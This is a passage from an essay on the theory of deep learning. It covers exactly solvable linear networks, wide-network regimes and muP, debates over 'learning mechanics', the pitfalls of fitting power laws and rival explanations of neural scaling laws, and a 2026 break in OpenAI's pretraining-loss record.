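The deep linear network is simple enough for theorists to calculate its whole course of training. It has several layers of weights but no fixed curve φ applied to the signal between them. It can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, because multiplying two tables of weights gives another table. The layers still affect each other's training, because the loss depends on products of weights from different layers.

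Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, first split the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent components. Each component links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s. If the network is learning facts about robins, owls, oaks and pines, a strong component might link the difference between animals and trees to many properties, such as moving or having roots. A weaker one might link the difference between robins and owls to having a red breast.

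Under conditions I'll come to in a moment, each component learns independently of the others, and the network handles it with just two effective weights in a chain, w₁ in the first layer and w₂ in the second. Their product a = w₁w₂ is how much of the component the network has learned so far. It should end up equal to s. The loss for this component is ½(s − w₁w₂)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

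τ·dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

τ·dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

where τ sets the time scale and is larger when the steps are smaller. If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, and the rule for differentiating a product then gives

τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because a is small, speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. Integrating from a starting value a₀ up to s/2 gives the time at which the component is half learned:

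t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.01, a component of strength 4 is half learned at about 0.75τ and a component of strength 1 at about 2.3τ. The network therefore learns to tell robins from trees well before it learns to tell them from owls.

The equations also show why. Each weight's rate of change is multiplied by the other weight, so while both are tiny they grow slowly and the loss stays on a plateau. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the other, and the component is learned quickly. I think a mechanist should count this as a mechanism of training. It has parts (the two layers), an activity (each scales the other's gradient) and an organisation (they sit in a chain), and breaking the organisation changes the result. With only one layer of weights, starting from zero, the equation is τ·da/dt = s − a, and every component is half learned at about 0.69τ whatever its strength,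 so learning no longer happens in stages. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* relies on this contrast, using the deep linear network as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

The theory answers several other what-if questions:

- If the starting weights were smaller, everything would come later and the stages would be further apart. With a₀ = 0.0001, the two half-times are about 1.3τ and 4.6τ.
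- If the training data made a relationship twice as strong, the network would learn it in roughly half the time.
- If the network had too few hidden neurons for all the components, it would keep the strongest and drop the rest.

The formula holds only if the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and equally variable, the steps are tiny, and the starting weights line up with the components. To check how much these conditions matter, Saxe and colleagues simulated networks on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a five-level family tree. A linear network that started from small random weights followed the formula closely. A network with a curved response did too, although the theory doesn't strictly cover it, and Saxe and colleagues caution that the agreement probably depends on the problem. The theory also interests psychologists. *A mathematical theory of semantic development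 in deep neural networks* (2018) uses deep linear networks to explain how a learner extracts the structure of concepts from experience, and Saxe and colleagues note that such networks reproduce aspects of how infants learn broad categories before narrow ones.

For a deep linear network, the theory also explains how the trained network works. Each component multiplies the amount of its input pattern by s to give the amount of its output pattern. The theory doesn't determine how the hidden neurons divide this computation, but the division doesn't affect the output. A physical theory can therefore explain a network's mechanism when that mechanism is a weighted sum. The success is somewhat limited, because a linear network has no hidden algorithm to find.

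### Very wide networks

Real networks transform the signal nonlinearly between layers, and the equations then usually have no exact solution. Theorists get around this by letting the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity, much as physicists do with the molecules in a gas. They can then track the distribution of neurons rather than each neuron individually.

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons outputs the scaled sum of their N contributions. The scaling determines how much each contribution must change during training. At the start, the contributions are random and partly cancel, so their sum is about √N in size, and dividing by √N keeps the output at a moderate size. If training then shifts every contribution by a small amount δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by Nδ/√N = √N·δ. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires a δ of only 1/√N, which is 0.01 with 10,000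 neurons and approaches zero as N grows. A very wide network can fit its data while its internal features stay almost at their random starting values. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

If we divide by N instead, the same shift changes the output by only δ. Each contribution must then change by about 1, however many neurons there are. This is the rich regime, in which neurons learn features.

The lazy regime is easier to solve because training amounts to linear regression with a fixed set of features. The result depends on a function called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. The trained network's answer to a new photograph is a weighted sum over the training photographs, in which those more similar to the new one, as measured by the kernel, have more influence. From the kernel and the data,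 theorists can predict the average error on new examples quite accurately. But Simon and colleagues point out that these theories often overestimate how much data a real network needs, because real networks learn features. Without feature learning, a mechanist also has little to look for inside the network.

The difference also appears in finite networks. In an experiment by Chizat and co-workers that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a student with 200 hidden neurons learns from a teacher with three. The runs differ only in a multiplier on the student's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the three directions that the teacher uses. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move. This is the sort of case the sceptic has in mind, since the loss falls in both networks even though they are quite different inside. Here, though,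 a physical theory predicts the difference from a quantity that the experimenter controls.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe a theory of the rich regime that tracks, layer by layer, how similar a network's internal responses to any two inputs are. It agrees well with simulated networks that have three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons each. The similarities show which inputs the network has come to treat alike, but they are averages over neurons, and one could reorganise the responses of all the neurons in a layer without changing the similarities. In another simulation, networks whose starting weights followed a bell-shaped distribution learned the same similarities as networks whose starting weights were +1 and −1, although the weights themselves had different distributions throughout. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues accept that predicting performance "commits one to coarse-graining away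 certain microscopic aspects of neural activity", and that those aspects may matter for understanding mechanisms.

### Tuning small networks to train large ones

The theory of wide networks has produced one widely known practical result, which concerns the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. If the rate is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, the loss fluctuates or diverges. Engineers find a good value by trying several. This would cost far too much for the largest models, so they would like to tune a small network and reuse its learning rate on the large one.

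With the usual way of setting up a network, a learning rate that suits a narrow network is too big for a wide one. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If each of a neuron's N incoming weights moves by δ in the helpful direction, the neuron's total input changes by about Nδ, so the same step has a larger effect in a wider network. Greg Yang and co-workers used the theory of infinitely wide networks to work out how the starting weights and learning rates should vary with width so that features keep changing by a sensible amount. They called the result the maximal update parametrization, or μP. In their test on transformers (the type of network behind chatbots), the best learning rate fell as the standard networks got wider but stayed nearly constant with μP.

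On Woodward's account this is a strong result, because the experimenters changed the width on purpose and the predicted relation held. But it does not fully explain why the method works so well. The theory concerns infinite width, whereas success in practice depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as networks widen. Simon and colleagues say that researchers have only begun to account for this. They also say that much of the field assumes real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They call this assumption the discretization hypothesis and admit that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

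### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues have results like these in mind when they argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging. Their April 2026 paper groups the evidence into five kinds, each with a counterpart in physics. Theorists have models they can solve exactly, as physicists have the hydrogen atom. They also have useful limits, such as infinite width, and simple empirical laws. They can separate the effects of different training settings, as engineers use a single number to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be smooth or turbulent. Finally, they find similar behaviour in networks with different designs and data.

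The edge of stability is an example of an empirical law that theorists later explained. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½λw², where λ measures how sharply it curves. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηλ) at every step. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so w overshoots the minimum by more each time. Experiments show that when a network trains on all its data at once, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. With η = 0.1, for example, it would settle around 20. The calculation explains why 2/η is special, and later work explained why the overshooting moves the network back towards flatter regions of the loss instead of making training fail. Why the curvature rises is still unclear for realistic networks.

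Simon and colleagues chose the name "learning mechanics" because they see gradients as moving a network's weights much as forces move an object. The paper explicitly restricts the theory to aggregate statistics and average-case predictions, as the sceptic says. It likens learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and adds a third level above them, psychology, which studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. It loosely compares these levels to Marr's, with physics corresponding to the physical implementation. The comparison is not quite right, because Marr's levels all describe a finished system, while learning mechanics is mostly about how training produces the system.

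Their other comparison, with evolution, seems better to me. Biologists can dissect an eye without knowing how it evolved, but evolution explains why eyes exist and why they have some odd features. Similarly, a theory of training might explain why networks form the circuits that interpretability researchers find. It could also test those researchers' assumptions, for instance that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activities, or that each circuit sits in a small part of the network. In turn, theorists have set out to explain mathematically several mechanisms that interpretability researchers discovered.

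### The review and its partial retraction

LawrenceC, the LessWrong reviewer who saw no hope of finding a particular network's algorithm this way, still recommends the paper to anyone serious about interpretability. *Quick paper review* also praises the physicists for setting out their case so that others can challenge it, but makes three main complaints.

One criticism is that the theory has yielded little of practical use. In LawrenceC's view, it has so far mainly led to more theory, which explains things experimenters already knew. The exception is μP and similar rules for choosing training settings, but LawrenceC argues that even these could be found by experiment or with a rough calculation on a toy model. Engineers who train large language models told LawrenceC that academic theories of this kind had not helped them.

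The complaint about algorithms also concerns auditing, because checking whether a particular model is safe requires knowing what that model does, and learning mechanics isn't designed to show this. The remaining complaint is that such a theory would cover only some important aspects of deep learning, and so would not justify the paper's title.

One commenter replied that the theory is impressive, and that its failure to connect with the largest models shows that the answers must lie in the data. LawrenceC was not persuaded, and pointed to toy models of how a network layer can represent more features than it has neurons. Those models use far less mathematics, yet they led to versions of the sparse autoencoder that at least one leading AI company uses in production.

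Simon and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They agree that a theory of large language models is a long way off, and for now they hope for "local theories" of particular parts of the process, such as learning-rate transfer. Their reply is reasonable, but it is about usefulness and doesn't address the point about algorithms.

Within days LawrenceC took some of the criticism back. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains that LawrenceC had remembered μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, when it grew out of two older lines of research, one on how signals travel through networks with random weights and the other on the rich regime in networks with a single hidden layer. μP therefore came from a tradition that had built on its own results and made falsifiable predictions that turned out to be right in practice. LawrenceC now recommends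 that tradition to mathematically minded newcomers. But the post still describes a theory of why trained networks generalise, why some designs work and which features a network will learn as "far from established".

### What physicists knew about the sun

A commenter on another of LawrenceC's posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, defended the theorists by imagining people before the Second World War who worried that the sun might destroy the Earth. Physicists then could treat a star as an idealised glowing body, which gave roughly the right colours. They understood the hydrogen atom well and most other matter badly. They had Newton's theory and Einstein's for different extremes, and a few instruments. None of these tools explained the sun on its own, and a critic might have concluded that physics was on the wrong track, but physicists eventually explained the sun by developing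 and combining such tools. The commenter thought that solvable toy models, infinite limits and interpretability methods might be at a similar stage.

LawrenceC answered that physicists already knew a good deal about the sun by the mid-1930s. Dark and bright lines in its spectrum had revealed helium in the nineteenth century, and in 1925 Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin published the composition of stellar atmospheres. Francis Aston's measurements had shown that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 per cent more than one helium nucleus, and Arthur Eddington argued that the missing mass was the source of the sun's energy. Astronomers had charted how a star's brightness varies with its temperature and mass. They had observed white dwarfs, one possible end for a star, and proposed neutron stars as another. Fossils and the pace of evolution showed that the sun must have burned steadily for at least hundreds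 of millions of years.

LawrenceC thinks the theory of deep learning has no counterpart to the two most important parts of this, knowing what the sun is made of and where its energy comes from. For a network, that would mean knowing how training produces a system that can do so much. Scaling laws resemble the charts of brightness and mass, and the infinite limits are perhaps a crude counterpart to the theories of dead stars.

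The sun's composition is an awkward example for the sceptic, though, because scientists worked it out from an aggregate measurement. The sun's spectrum mixes light from a vast number of atoms. Scientists could identify the elements from it because chemists had already heated elements one by one in the laboratory and recorded which lines each gives off. Aggregate measurements can identify the parts of a system if someone has a key that links them to the parts. The overlaps between student and teacher neurons work in the same way, with the teacher as the key. There is no such key yet for a network that labels photographs, and it is hard to see how mathematics alone could supply one.

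LawrenceC conceded that the comparison also gives some support to pure theory. Physicists studying the sun eventually needed more research in pure quantum theory, though in 1935 it might have seemed irrelevant. They used it to calculate how fast hydrogen fuses and to explain why the sun appeared to emit too few of the particles called neutrinos. But LawrenceC finds a better warning in Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century calculation that the sun was around 20 million years old, which was far too young to fit the fossil record. Even the most skilled physicist of the time could not have corrected the figure, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity or that mass could turn into energy. LawrenceC wants more research on theory, but also wants anyone who proposes a theory to explain large parts of deep learning to identify its new idea or produce surprising experimental results. That demand seems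 fair, and μP has produced such results, at least for training.

### Which questions the theories reach

Of the four questions about the network that labels rabbits and turtles, these theories best answer why training succeeded. The deep linear network explains plateaus and the order of learning. The edge of stability and μP explain a good deal about step sizes in networks used in practice. Gaps remain. For example, no one has satisfactorily explained why some more elaborate versions of gradient descent work so much better than the plain one for language models.

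The theories are less able to explain why networks perform well on new photographs. They can calculate the error rate for a student with a known teacher, and for a lazy network given its kernel and its data. For realistic networks that learn features, they can't yet derive even the exponents of the scaling laws. A 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the subject of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, shows how hard the problem is. They trained standard image classifiers on photographs with randomly scrambled labels. The networks memorised these labels almost perfectly, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. The same networks, trained the same way on the true labels, did well on new images. An explanation of generalisation that mentions only the network and the training method must therefore be incomplete, because it would apply to both cases.

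The theory of lazy networks can partly explain the mislabelled rabbit. In the lazy regime, the network's answer to a photograph is a weighted sum over the training photographs, so one can check which of them contributed most to the answer "turtle". They may have been pictures of turtles on wet rocks. Simon and colleagues mention that researchers already use the neural tangent kernel to trace outputs back to training data in this way, and that the fine-tuning of language models seems to take place close to the lazy regime. This method explains the mistake by the training data and by what the network treats as similar, but it leaves out the steps by which the network got from the rock to the label.

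The remaining question is how this particular network gets from a photograph to a label. The theories can explain a network's mechanism only when the network is linear, or when the theorist has built the task and so knows beforehand what each neuron might learn to do. Arithmetic on a clock face is another such task, and some theories of it predict the features that networks learn. For ordinary photographs, theorists would first have to define what counts as a feature, which Simon and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

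## What a power law shows and what it leaves open

The sceptic's third premise is that many different mechanisms can produce the same aggregate relation. This premise looks strongest for power laws, because word frequencies, city populations and neural network losses all follow them at least roughly, and have little else in common.

### Fitting a straight line

A power law y = A·x^(−α) is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. If a network with a million weights has a loss of 4 and one with 100 million has a loss of 2, the line falls by log 2 over a horizontal distance of log 100, so α is log 2 / log 100, or about 0.15. With more than two points, a computer finds the line that fits them best.

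The trouble is that many other curves also look straight on logarithmic axes. The lognormal distribution, which arises when many random factors multiply together, traces a parabola there, and a short piece of a wide parabola is hard to tell from a line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, showed that drawing a line through a histogram on logarithmic axes can give badly wrong exponents, and can seem to fit well even when the data come from another distribution. They instead estimate the exponent directly from the n data points above some minimum size x_min:

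α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

Next they generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and check whether the real data deviate from it more than the artificial data usually do. Then they check whether a rival such as the lognormal fits better. They tried this on 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. They ruled out a power law for seven, and they found it truly convincing against every rival only for the frequencies of words in English.

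In *Critical Truths About Power Laws*, Stumpf and Porter (2012) suggest as a rule of thumb that a power law should form a straight line on a log-log plot over at least a hundredfold range on both axes. Even then, they ask for a mechanism that would produce it. In their view, most reported power laws meet neither requirement.

Clauset and colleagues' procedure is for distributions, such as how many words have a given frequency. It doesn't carry over directly to scaling laws, which relate two measured quantities. Stumpf and Porter's rule that a power law should hold over at least a hundredfold range on both axes does carry over, but scaling laws meet it on only one axis. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, across a very wide range of sizes. With an exponent this small, halving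 the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights, and nobody has observed anything close to a hundredfold fall in loss.

The loss also has a floor, because no network can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a constant plus two power laws:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here D is the number of tokens in the training text. The exponent for size is now 0.34, more than four times as large as before, and much of the difference may come from the floor. Without the data term, this formula gives a loss of 2.46 for 100 million weights and 2.04 for a billion. A line through those two points, with no floor subtracted, has a slope of only −0.08. The exponent that a theorist has to explain therefore depends on the floor, which nobody can measure directly.

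### Random typing

The linguist George Zipf made the word-frequency law famous. The second most common word in a long text appears about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Zipf attributed this to a compromise between speakers, who prefer a small vocabulary, and listeners, who prefer a different word for each meaning.

Miller (1957), in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, got nearly the same law without any speakers or listeners. Imagine a monkey hitting 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, and count as a word whatever lies between two spaces. Each additional letter makes any particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of the new length. Moving 26 times further down the ranking therefore lowers the frequency 27 times, which gives a slope of −log 27/log 26, or about −1.01. (The plot is really a staircase, because all words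 of the same length are equally common. Making some keys likelier than others smooths out the steps.)

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon had derived a similar law from another process, in which a writer reuses each word in proportion to how often it has already appeared. Zipf's law is therefore poor evidence for Zipf's explanation of it. We can still tell the monkey's text from English by looking at the words instead of the slope, because the monkey types "hte" as often as "the".

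### Two routes to the same exponent

The same thing can happen with neural networks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's ability consists of many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, each of which it either has or lacks. Suppose the k-th most useful skill comes up with frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), each use of a missing skill adds the same amount to the loss, and training finds the most useful skills first. For a network with n skills, the loss above the floor is then proportional to the sum of k^(−1.5) over all the skills after the n-th, which is close to 2n^(−0.5). If each skill takes up the same number of weights, this loss falls as N^(−0.5), where N is the total number of weights.

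Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, base their argument on the geometry of the data. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light, so photographs of faces lie near a curved surface with relatively few dimensions. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function on a surface with d dimensions by cutting the surface into patches and using a linear function on each. With N weights, it can use about N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). The error on each patch is proportional to the width squared. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d), or N^(−0.5) when d = 8.

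On both accounts, a hundred times as many weights cut the loss tenfold, so we can't tell from the plot which is right. An experimenter could find out with an artificial task made up of subtasks of chosen frequencies, with inputs on a surface of a chosen dimension:

- If we change the frequencies from k^(−1.5) to k^(−2) and leave the inputs alone, the exponent should rise from 0.5 to 1 on the skills account and stay the same on the surface account.
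- If we raise the dimension from 8 to 16 and leave the frequencies alone, the exponent should stay the same on the skills account and halve to 0.25 on the surface account.

Varying the amount of data also tests the two accounts. Suppose a network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill. Of D examples, about D·k^(−1.5) involve the k-th skill, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(2/3) and the loss falls as D^(−1/3). On the surface account, the examples limit the patches just as the weights do, so the exponent is again 0.5. A hundred times as much data would cut the loss 4.6-fold under the skills account and tenfold under the surface account.

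We can compare both accounts with existing measurements for language models. If the exponent for weights is α, the skills account predicts α/(1 + α) for data, while the surface account predicts that the two exponents are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.34 for weights and 0.28 for data. The skills account predicts 0.25 for data, which is closer than the surface account's 0.34. But in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the original data from the published plots, fitted it again, and got about 0.35 for weights and 0.37 for data. Those figures fit the surface account better. The exponents are not known well enough to decide between two quite different theories.

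### Rival explanations of the scaling laws

In one of the later proposals, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue that two measurable properties of text determine the exponent for data. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as n^(−γ) when the number n of known preceding tokens grows. After training on D tokens, the random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√D, so a network can detect correlations out to a distance that grows as D^(1/(2β)). If it uses all the text within that distance, its loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

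They tested this by training small language models from scratch on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponents closely matched the measured ones. This is stronger evidence than a fitted curve, because they measured β and γ from the text and had no parameters left to adjust. The test was small and covered only networks limited by data.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explain the exponent for size by interference between features, a third mechanism that could produce the measured value. A layer with m neurons often represents far more than m features, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. For two random directions in m dimensions, the square of the overlap averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss from interference, for a broad range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues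 found roughly this pattern of overlaps and losses in several families of openly available language models. If a network's depth grows along with its width, the number of weights grows as about the cube of the width. The exponent for weights would then be about ⅓, close to both fitted values, 0.34 and 0.35.

A theory that considers only the data cannot fully explain a scaling exponent, because the exponent can also depend on how the network trains. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2025) compares lazy networks, whose features hardly change, with networks that learn features. The exponents were the same on easy tasks, but on some hard tasks feature learning nearly doubled the exponent for training time.

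The skills and surface accounts have also passed tests, mostly on tasks suited to them. Michaud and colleagues built a task from many small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, yet the total loss fell smoothly as a power law. In real language models, they found that as the models grew, the loss dropped suddenly on some tokens and gradually on others. Sharma and Kaplan varied the dimension of the data in a student–teacher setup and found that the exponent followed the 4/d rule. Their tests on photographs and language were harder to interpret, partly because estimates of a surface's dimension are uncertain.

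These accounts could both be true. A network could learn skills in order of use and also be affected by crowding, and which of the two limits its performance could depend on its size. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the open problems of learning mechanics, and no theory yet robustly predicts the exponents for the kinds of networks that companies deploy.

### One curve for every size

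A scaling law usually describes the loss at the end of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the loss throughout training. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on small images and on records of chess games, training each network for the length of time that makes the best use of computing power at its size. They subtracted the estimated floor from each loss curve, then rescaled the curve so that the length of training and the final loss both equalled 1. The rescaled curves for all the sizes almost exactly matched. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled curves for different sizes differed less, over much of training, than the unscaled curves from different random starts at a single size.

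Physicists know similar collapses from phase transitions, where a theory called the renormalization group accounts for them. Here, some algebra accounts for the simplest case. Suppose that after t tokens a network with p weights has a loss above the floor of

t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

in suitable units. The computing power used is proportional to t·p. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so at the end of training the first term is always r = ν/μ times the second. After a fraction x of the training, the rescaled loss is

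(r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

and the size p has dropped out. With μ = ν = 0.5, for instance, every network has one and a half times its final loss above the floor when a quarter of its training is done. This covers training at a constant learning rate. For other schedules the curves aren't sums of power laws, and Qiu and colleagues explain their shapes with a simple model of the noise from random batches.

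The collapse doesn't help us choose between the explanations based on skills, surfaces and crowding, because any mechanism that gives a sum of two power laws will also give the collapse. But it can reveal bad training settings. When Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with a single learning rate for all widths, the rescaled curves no longer matched, even for small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. Letting the training data grow slightly too fast with network size had a similar effect. So one aggregate statistic can reveal a difference in how networks train that another hides, a possibility the sceptic's premise leaves out.

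### Power laws in the weights themselves

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney look for power laws inside trained networks. For a layer with a table of weights W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which show how strongly the layer stretches its input along different directions. If the weights were independent random numbers, random matrix theory predicts that the histogram of eigenvalues would have a sharp upper edge. In trained networks, the histogram often has a long tail beyond that edge. Martin and Mahoney fit the tail with a power law λ^(−α), and in well-trained layers α is usually between about 2 and 6.

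In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (2021), Martin, Peng and Mahoney applied this to hundreds of published networks. Within a family of similar networks, those with smaller α usually performed better. The researchers could tell from the weights alone that OpenAI's original GPT was less well trained than GPT-2. This could be useful to someone who has a model but not its data.

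Other researchers dispute both the fit and what it means. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that most of the eigenvalues behave as they would in a random matrix, and that the large ones do not in general follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney themselves found, in networks from a prediction contest, that a measure could rank all the networks well but do badly within groups of similar design, or the reverse. The cause of the heavy tails is also unsettled. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, name three factors that can produce them: correlations in the data, low effective temperature in training, and a bias in the structure of the network.

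Even a perfect power-law fit would not show what a layer does. Multiplying W by any rotation leaves the eigenvalues of WᵀW unchanged, but the next layer then receives scrambled signals and the network usually produces nonsense. A working network and a broken one can therefore have identical eigenvalues in every layer, which proves the third premise for this statistic.

### The break in OpenAI's record

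Most scaling studies use networks trained for the study. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published measurements of OpenAI's own models and proposed that developers adopt this kind of measurement as a shared yardstick for safety standards. The measure is log-perplexity, the usual loss for language models. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages over the text (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Pachocki's text was OpenAI code that the company had held back from training.

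According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight segments to the record of loss against date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

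An ordinary scaling law leads one to expect the opposite. Suppose the loss above a floor L₀ falls as C^(−a), where C is computing power, and C grows by the same percentage every year. The loss then falls at the rate

dL/dt = −a·g·(L − L₀)

where g is the growth rate of log C. As the loss approaches its floor, the yearly improvement should shrink.

Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, but the made-up values L₀ = 0.5 and a = 0.05 show the size of the discrepancy. When the loss is near 0.9, a fall of 0.022 a year requires computing power to triple annually, which is plausible. When the loss is near 0.85, a fall of 0.156 a year requires computing power to grow more than 7,000-fold annually, which is implausible. Under these assumptions, something other than steady growth in computing power changed in early 2026.

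The constants in a scaling law, however, hold only for one recipe and one body of data, and both keep improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained recipes from different years on data from different years. At the small scale they studied, better data raised efficiency 12-fold from 2019 to 2025, while better models raised it 3.7-fold. They compared the networks on benchmark questions because losses aren't comparable between networks trained on different data.

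One of several possible causes of the break, suggested by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years are the anomaly. Anthropic's curve gives the idea some support. It also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Techkoll reports METR's suggestion that this difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test texts, though, so the comparison is loose.

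The shape of the graph could also come from how the loss was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4. If the newer models split the same code into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token goes up. Failing to correct for this would have hidden some progress in the slow years and made the later acceleration look sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

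The fitted lines show when the trend changed but not which of these explanations is right. Astronomers once had the same problem. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path because of an undiscovered planet, Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and some astronomers looked for another planet, but the cause was an error in the theory of gravity. The discrepancy alone didn't show which kind of cause to look for. For OpenAI's models, one could start with the plot that Raschka asks for, which has computing power instead of date on the horizontal axis. If the break disappears, the cause was more computing power. If it remains, one could train small models with the old and new recipes, as Patel and Han did.

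### Loss and ability

Networks can apparently become much more capable with little change in their loss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. Jared Kaplan, who helped lead the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, reports a similar result for Anthropic's models. Techkoll quotes him as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, greatly increased their capabilities but hardly changed the loss.

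The loss also shows a break in early 2026 that does not appear in METR's and Epoch AI's capability indices. METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which affects their test scores but not their loss. In principle, a very capable model can even have a terrible loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical one that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its log-perplexity on ordinary text is infinite.

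The loss is still useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But such a forecast relies on a link between loss and ability that researchers have to establish separately and that later training can change.

### What an exponent rules out

Defenders of scaling laws can answer the third premise with the history of Kepler's third law, T² = Ka³. Suppose the sun's pull weakens with distance as 1/aⁿ. For circular orbits, Newton's mechanics then gives

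T² ∝ a^(n+1)

If the sun's pull weakened in proportion to distance, a planet four times as far out would have a year four times as long. If it weakened as the cube of distance, the year would be 16 times as long. Under Kepler's law, the year is eight times as long, so the pull must weaken as the square of distance. Several of Newton's contemporaries arrived at the inverse square this way before he published. The exponent ruled out nearly every candidate for how gravity varies with distance, but it didn't show what gravity is.

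The exponents of neural scaling laws can also rule out some explanations. If every skill were equally common, the loss would fall in a straight line as a network gained skills, and then stop. If each skill were half as common as the one before, the loss above the floor would halve with every new skill. A power law rules out both distributions of skills. The relation between the exponents for weights and data can rule out more, once someone measures them accurately enough. Scaling laws also meet part of Woodward's standard, because experimenters have varied the size of networks and the amount of data and found that the power law held. So we can say how a larger network would have changed the loss, at least within the range they tested.

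Neural networks are a harder case than planets. Newton's mechanics linked each possible force law to a single exponent, so measuring the exponent identified the force law. Skills, surfaces and crowding can each produce a range of exponents, sometimes the same one, and several may operate together. The third premise is therefore right that a scaling law alone won't identify the mechanism, but the law may still help in finding it. As with Miller's monkey, the candidate mechanisms differ in other ways that an experimenter can check.

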